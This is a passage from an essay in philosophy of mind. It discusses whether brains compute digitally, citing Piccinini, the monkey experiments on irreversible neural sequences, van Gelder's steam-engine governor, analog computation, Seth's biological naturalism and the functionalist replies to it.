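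Hardware limits which architectures are possible, and an architecture limits which algorithms can run. Fodor's language of thought requires symbols in a digital code and parts that can process them. Piccinini argues that if brains lack such parts, the theory is false, and its defenders cannot dismiss their absence as a detail of implementation.

A neuron either fires or does not, which is why neurons looked digital to McCulloch and Pitts, but a digit also needs a definite place in a string. Suppose a neuron fires 3 milliseconds and 11 milliseconds after some starting point. Dividing the first 12 milliseconds into 4-millisecond slots gives the string 101, while 2-millisecond slots give 010001. In a computer, a clock sets the length of the slots, but neuroscientists have found nothing in the brain that does so with the necessary precision. A neuron affects other neurons mostly through how often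 and when it fires, both of which vary by degree.

| A digital computer with a separate memory | What neuroscientists find in brains |
|---|---|
| States of a fixed number of types | Firing rates and timings that vary by degree |
| Digits in a definite order | Spikes that are only loosely synchronized |
| Memory at addresses, apart from the processor | The same neurons process, store and learn |
| Precise wiring | A mixture of orderly and random connections |

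Some researchers have proposed that the missing digital memory is in RNA molecules inside neurons. RNA has a digital structure, and there is evidence that it plays some part in memory. Piccinini replies that the results of any such molecular computer would have to become spikes before they could affect other neurons or move a muscle, and spikes are not digital.

Piccinini accepts a limited form of the language of thought. People talk to themselves silently, and brain recordings show that neural activity mirrors some of the structure of the sentences people hear and speak. Piccinini concludes that some neural representations are language-like but not digital, and that the brain processes them as it does everything else, using many features besides their grammar.

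This changes the language of thought's account of mental causation. In Block's adding circuit, each gate responds to a voltage only as a 1 or a 0, so the symbol's form determines what happens next. If Piccinini is right, the brain has no short list of forms to respond to. A thought about sharks may lead to a thought about danger partly because of its structure and partly because of many graded details that a digital machine is built to ignore, some of which have no counterpart in a sentence.

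### A digital machine made of neurons

The obvious reply is that the digital machine might exist at a higher level, and two anonymous readers of Piccinini's paper said so in almost the same words. The voltages in a computer chip also vary continuously, but engineers still get 1s and 0s out of them. Large populations of neurons might likewise settle into a few stable states that behave like symbols, so that a messy network implements a digital virtual machine.

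Piccinini answers that a virtual machine, as computer scientists use the term, is a program in the memory of a digital computer. It needs stored instructions, addresses and a way to keep track of them, and whether brains have these is disputed. This is correct about the term but does not rule out the idea. The readers were asking whether the states of a neural population could match the states of a symbol system, and a population could pass the swapping tests that Geiger and colleagues devised without containing any addresses.

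Language models also give a reason to doubt the short answer. Piccinini counts them as nondigital in how they represent language, because they use values on continuous scales, yet they run on digital chips. If a digital machine can support a graded system, it is not obvious why a graded machine could not support a digital one.

Piccinini gives a better answer elsewhere in the paper. Getting a digital code out of continuous states takes "heroic engineering", including exact clocks, careful placement of components, and controls that make the machine ignore whatever happens between valid states. This regulation leaves physical traces, which neuroscientists have not found. Even the representations they find in large populations of neurons are graded.

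How much this absence proves depends on how well neuroscientists could detect such a machine. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a simple microprocessor whose design is fully known, and failed to recover its organization. Piccinini points out that another team had reconstructed the chip in 2010 by tracing its circuits in finer detail. Nobody has traced a human brain in that detail, so the evidence against a hidden digital level is good but not final. Piccinini also allows one possible exception, that some neural systems may come close to digital computation when people follow memorized instructions, as in doing long division in their heads.

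Piccinini thinks a mind might be separable from its brain even if the brain does not literally run software, because the brain could still have an organization that another system could share. The frequency and timing of a neuron's spikes affect other neurons, but neither is defined in terms of ions or cell membranes, so another material could in principle carry the same signals. Piccinini cites deep networks as evidence, since they reproduce some of the principles by which neurons compute in a physically very different system.

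### A sequence that monkeys could not reverse

If what the brain does depends on its wiring, a person should not be able to reprogram it at will. Oby, Degenhart, Grigsby and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this prediction in *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*. They used a brain-computer interface to record activity in monkeys' motor cortex, the area that controls movement, and turn it into the movements of a cursor. This let the monkeys watch how their neural activity unfolded and try to change it.

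The activity normally passed through its patterns in a characteristic order. Oby and colleagues then challenged the monkeys to produce the patterns in a different order, in some cases the exact reverse. The monkeys had visual feedback and the prospect of a reward, Pecchia reports in *The one-way paths of neural population activity*, but they could not do it. They still failed after extended practice, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Neural Population Activity is a One-Way Highway* (2025).

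A loop of three units shows why wiring can have this effect. Unit 1 excites unit 2, unit 2 excites unit 3, and unit 3 excites unit 1. Once unit 1 is active, activity cycles in the order 1, 2, 3. Reversing the order would require three new connections, or an outside input strong enough to override the existing ones.

A programmer can reverse Bubblesort by changing one instruction, and an engineer can reverse an artificial version of the three-unit loop almost as easily by writing new weights into the file. The monkeys could not edit their connections in a comparable way. The experiment therefore favours the network analogy's account of where knowledge is stored, but it also shows one way that brains differ from artificial networks.

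The limit applies to short periods. Byron Yu, one of the researchers, told Pecchia that the sequences are "obligatory on a one-to-two-hour timescale". The neuroscientist Amy Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, a commentary on the study, likewise writes that the dynamics cannot change rapidly. Given more time, brains can develop new patterns of activity. World Wide's *Neural Population Perspectives on Learning and Motor Control*, a seminar abstract, describes monkeys that did so over several days when faced with a difficult new mapping between their neural activity and a cursor, and they got better at the task.

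Activity in the motor cortex can also unfold at different speeds. Yin and Andersen (2025) studied cursor movements that lasted from a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds, and found that the population's dynamics effectively paused during the long ones. The animals in the reversal experiment may have faced a limit on the order of the patterns more than on their timing.

A simulated network with the same fixed connections would be just as unable to run these sequences backwards, so the experiment does not show that only neurons could have them. It does, however, affect how we understand mental causation. The monkeys presumably wanted the reward and could see what they had to do to get it, but this did not change the order in which their neurons fired. A desire can act only through changes that the existing circuits allow, whereas the software analogy suggests a machine that will carry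 out any instruction it receives.

### The steam-engine governor

Some philosophers concluded that the search for a program was misguided from the start. In 1995 Tim van Gelder proposed that the mind might be less like a computer than like the governor James Watt fitted to steam engines in the eighteenth century. The governor keeps an engine at a steady speed when its load or steam pressure changes. Two arms with metal balls at their ends hang from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the linkage opens the valve.

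A programmer would probably solve the problem in steps. Measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how far to move the valve, move it and start again. Watt's governor has no such steps. One equation describes how the angle of its arms, *θ*, changes:

*d*²*θ*/*dt*² = *ω*² cos *θ* sin *θ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *θ* − *r* *dθ*/*dt*

Here *ω* is the speed of the spindle, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* depends on friction. The first term on the right swings the arms outwards, the second pulls them down and the third slows their movement. If the speed stays constant, the arms settle at the angle where the first two terms cancel, which is given by cos *θ* = *g*/(*lω²*). With arms half a metre long, the angle is about 44 degrees from the vertical at 50 turns a minute and about 60 degrees at 60 turns.

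While the engine is changing speed, the angle does not match the speed in this simple way, because each is constantly altering the other. Van Gelder argued that "represents" is too crude a word for this relation, and that because the governor has no representations, it does not compute. Cognition might be similar. On this dynamical view, brain, body and surroundings influence one another continuously, and scientists should explain behaviour with equations that describe how the whole system changes. Seth regards the approach as a good example of how to study the brain without assuming that it computes.

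The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed, because the valve uses it to respond to that speed. If so, the governor also meets Maley's criterion for an analog computer, since the angle is the only property of the arms that the linkage responds to. The example would then show only that a system can work without a program, not without computation.

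If the mind works like the governor, a belief might be like the length of the governor's arms, a lasting condition that affects how everything else changes. It would not trigger the next step, because there are no separate steps. Interventions still make sense, since an engineer who ties the arms at 60 degrees will hold the valve partly closed whatever the engine does. But there is no clear moment at which the cause has finished and the effect begins. This account fits a hand that keeps adjusting to a moving glass better than it fits Clouseau's reasoning about trains.

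The governor example does not tie a mind to one material either. An electronic circuit whose voltages obeyed the same equation could control the valve just as well. But a governor disconnected from its engine regulates nothing, and a copied mind with no body or surroundings might lack parts of the system that did the thinking. The dynamical view is therefore a stronger objection to separating a mind from its body and the world than to separating it from neurons.

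### Copying an analog brain

Maley thinks the brain is probably an analog computer. He also holds that every kind of computer can be made of many different materials, including gears, flowing liquids and Tinkertoys. This is compatible with his suggestion that analog computers have no algorithm separate from their mechanism, as a slide rule shows.

A slide rule multiplies by adding lengths proportional to logarithms. To multiply 2 by 3, the user places lengths of 0.301 and 0.477 units end to end and reads off the number that corresponds to 0.778, which is 6. An electronic circuit can do the same by adding 0.301 volts and 0.477 volts. The two devices share a relation between magnitudes, but neither follows a list of steps that could be written down and run on the other.

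The copy will be slightly wrong, however. If the circuit produces 0.776 volts, the answer is about 5.97, and nothing in the circuit corrects it to 6. A digital machine corrects such errors, so even a copy of a copy is exact, but they would build up over a series of analog copies. A mind built this way might survive one move with a few changes of character and be hard to recognize after twenty.

The analog view better explains how what a state represents can matter to what it causes. Maley's analog computer represents a number by a voltage of the same size, so a larger number has a larger effect. A digital code does not resemble its number in this way. The resemblance explains why effects vary with what the states represent, though a sceptic can still doubt whether meaning itself causes anything.

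Piccinini doubts that the brain is a digital or an analog computer. Spikes are all-or-none, unlike the smoothly varying signals in an analog computer, but their rates and timing do vary smoothly. He therefore treats neural computation as a type of its own.

### Living tissue

The most direct challenge to separability comes from biology. Seth argues that the brain has no sharp line between "mindware" and "wetware" like the one between software and hardware. A neuron has to keep itself alive as well as send signals, and the two activities affect each other. Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He does not claim that life must be carbon-based.

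Seth criticises a well-known thought experiment in which a brain is replaced one cell at a time. Each silicon replacement responds to every input exactly as the original cell would have, so the person's behaviour never changes. It seems unlikely that replacing one cell would end the person's consciousness, and just as unlikely that consciousness would fade while the person went on talking about it as before. If neither happens, silicon can support a mind.

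Ned Block has objected that this argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. If consciousness depends on living cells, it would change as they were replaced, and the person might not notice. Others doubt that the replacement cells could exist. The philosopher Rosa Cao cites nitric oxide, a chemical messenger that passes freely through cell membranes instead of crossing at synapses. A silicon neuron would have to detect it in too many places to be workable. According to a 2023 study by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, some spikes also help protect the neuron that fires them from a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds. Nothing inside a replacement that didn't need this protection would trigger those spikes, and if they were missing, the cells that receive its signals would behave differently.

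One could reply by imagining replacements that reproduce all of this. Seth answers that imagining something that may be physically impossible tells us little about the real world. That is a fair answer to the thought experiment, but the examples show less than they may seem to. A replacement has to preserve the effects that matter to the mind, and nobody knows whether those include every spike a neuron fires for its own health. People with cochlear implants hear through electronics that reproduce very little of the ear's biology, although the implant only supplies the brain with signals and does none of the thinking.

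The question of which details matter is close to what Rosas and colleagues formalized as causal closure. Seth, who cites their work, warns that evolution may not have produced such closure in brains. Without it, a complete account of why one thought follows another would have to mention metabolism. Mental states would still affect behaviour, but one could not understand or copy them on their own. If closure holds for some kinds of thinking, those kinds could be separable from their material even if others are not, so a machine might be able to reason about a glass of water without feeling thirst. Seth allows for such a division, in which some aspects of the mind are computational but consciousness is not.

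### The functionalist reply

Functionalists can accept much of the biology. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth, Kleiner argues that living things happen to have most of the properties Seth emphasizes, but nonliving things could have them too. Engineers already build chips that work in continuous time and with finely timed signals, and Hinton proposed mortal computation with practical devices in mind. If a machine could also maintain itself, a biological naturalist would have to call it alive or find some further property that it lacked. Kleiner fears that biological naturalism could become a search for whatever machines cannot yet do.

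Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, separate arguments against functionalism from arguments against digital machines. Someone who believes that a mind requires analog computation would rule out today's computers but can still be a functionalist, because the requirement concerns organization rather than material. A claim that carbon itself is essential does concern material, but Campero and colleagues suggest that defenders of biology usually have something more practical in mind, such as carbon's strong bonds and convenient waste products. A silicon creature that breathed oxygen would have to expel solid silica instead of carbon dioxide gas.

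Seth later co-wrote a report that treats the issue in a similar way, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026). It describes systems at five levels, from outward behaviour to the relation between an organism and its environment. It treats a theory's requirement for a particular material as a limit on what can realize the functions at these levels, rather than as a level of its own. On this approach, the dispute is mainly about how detailed a functional description must be. The more detail it needs, the fewer materials will fit it, and a description that included every chemical reaction in a neuron might fit only neurons.

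Putnam defined mental states by the tables of probabilistic machines. Kleiner instead allows mathematical descriptions of any kind, which makes functionalism broad enough to cover analog chips, governors and perhaps cells. Biological naturalism can then be defined as the claim that no such description captures what all conscious creatures have in common. If that were true, no machine that engineers build from a specification would be conscious. It would also be hard to say what being conscious causes, because no general law could state which feature of a conscious creature affects what it does.
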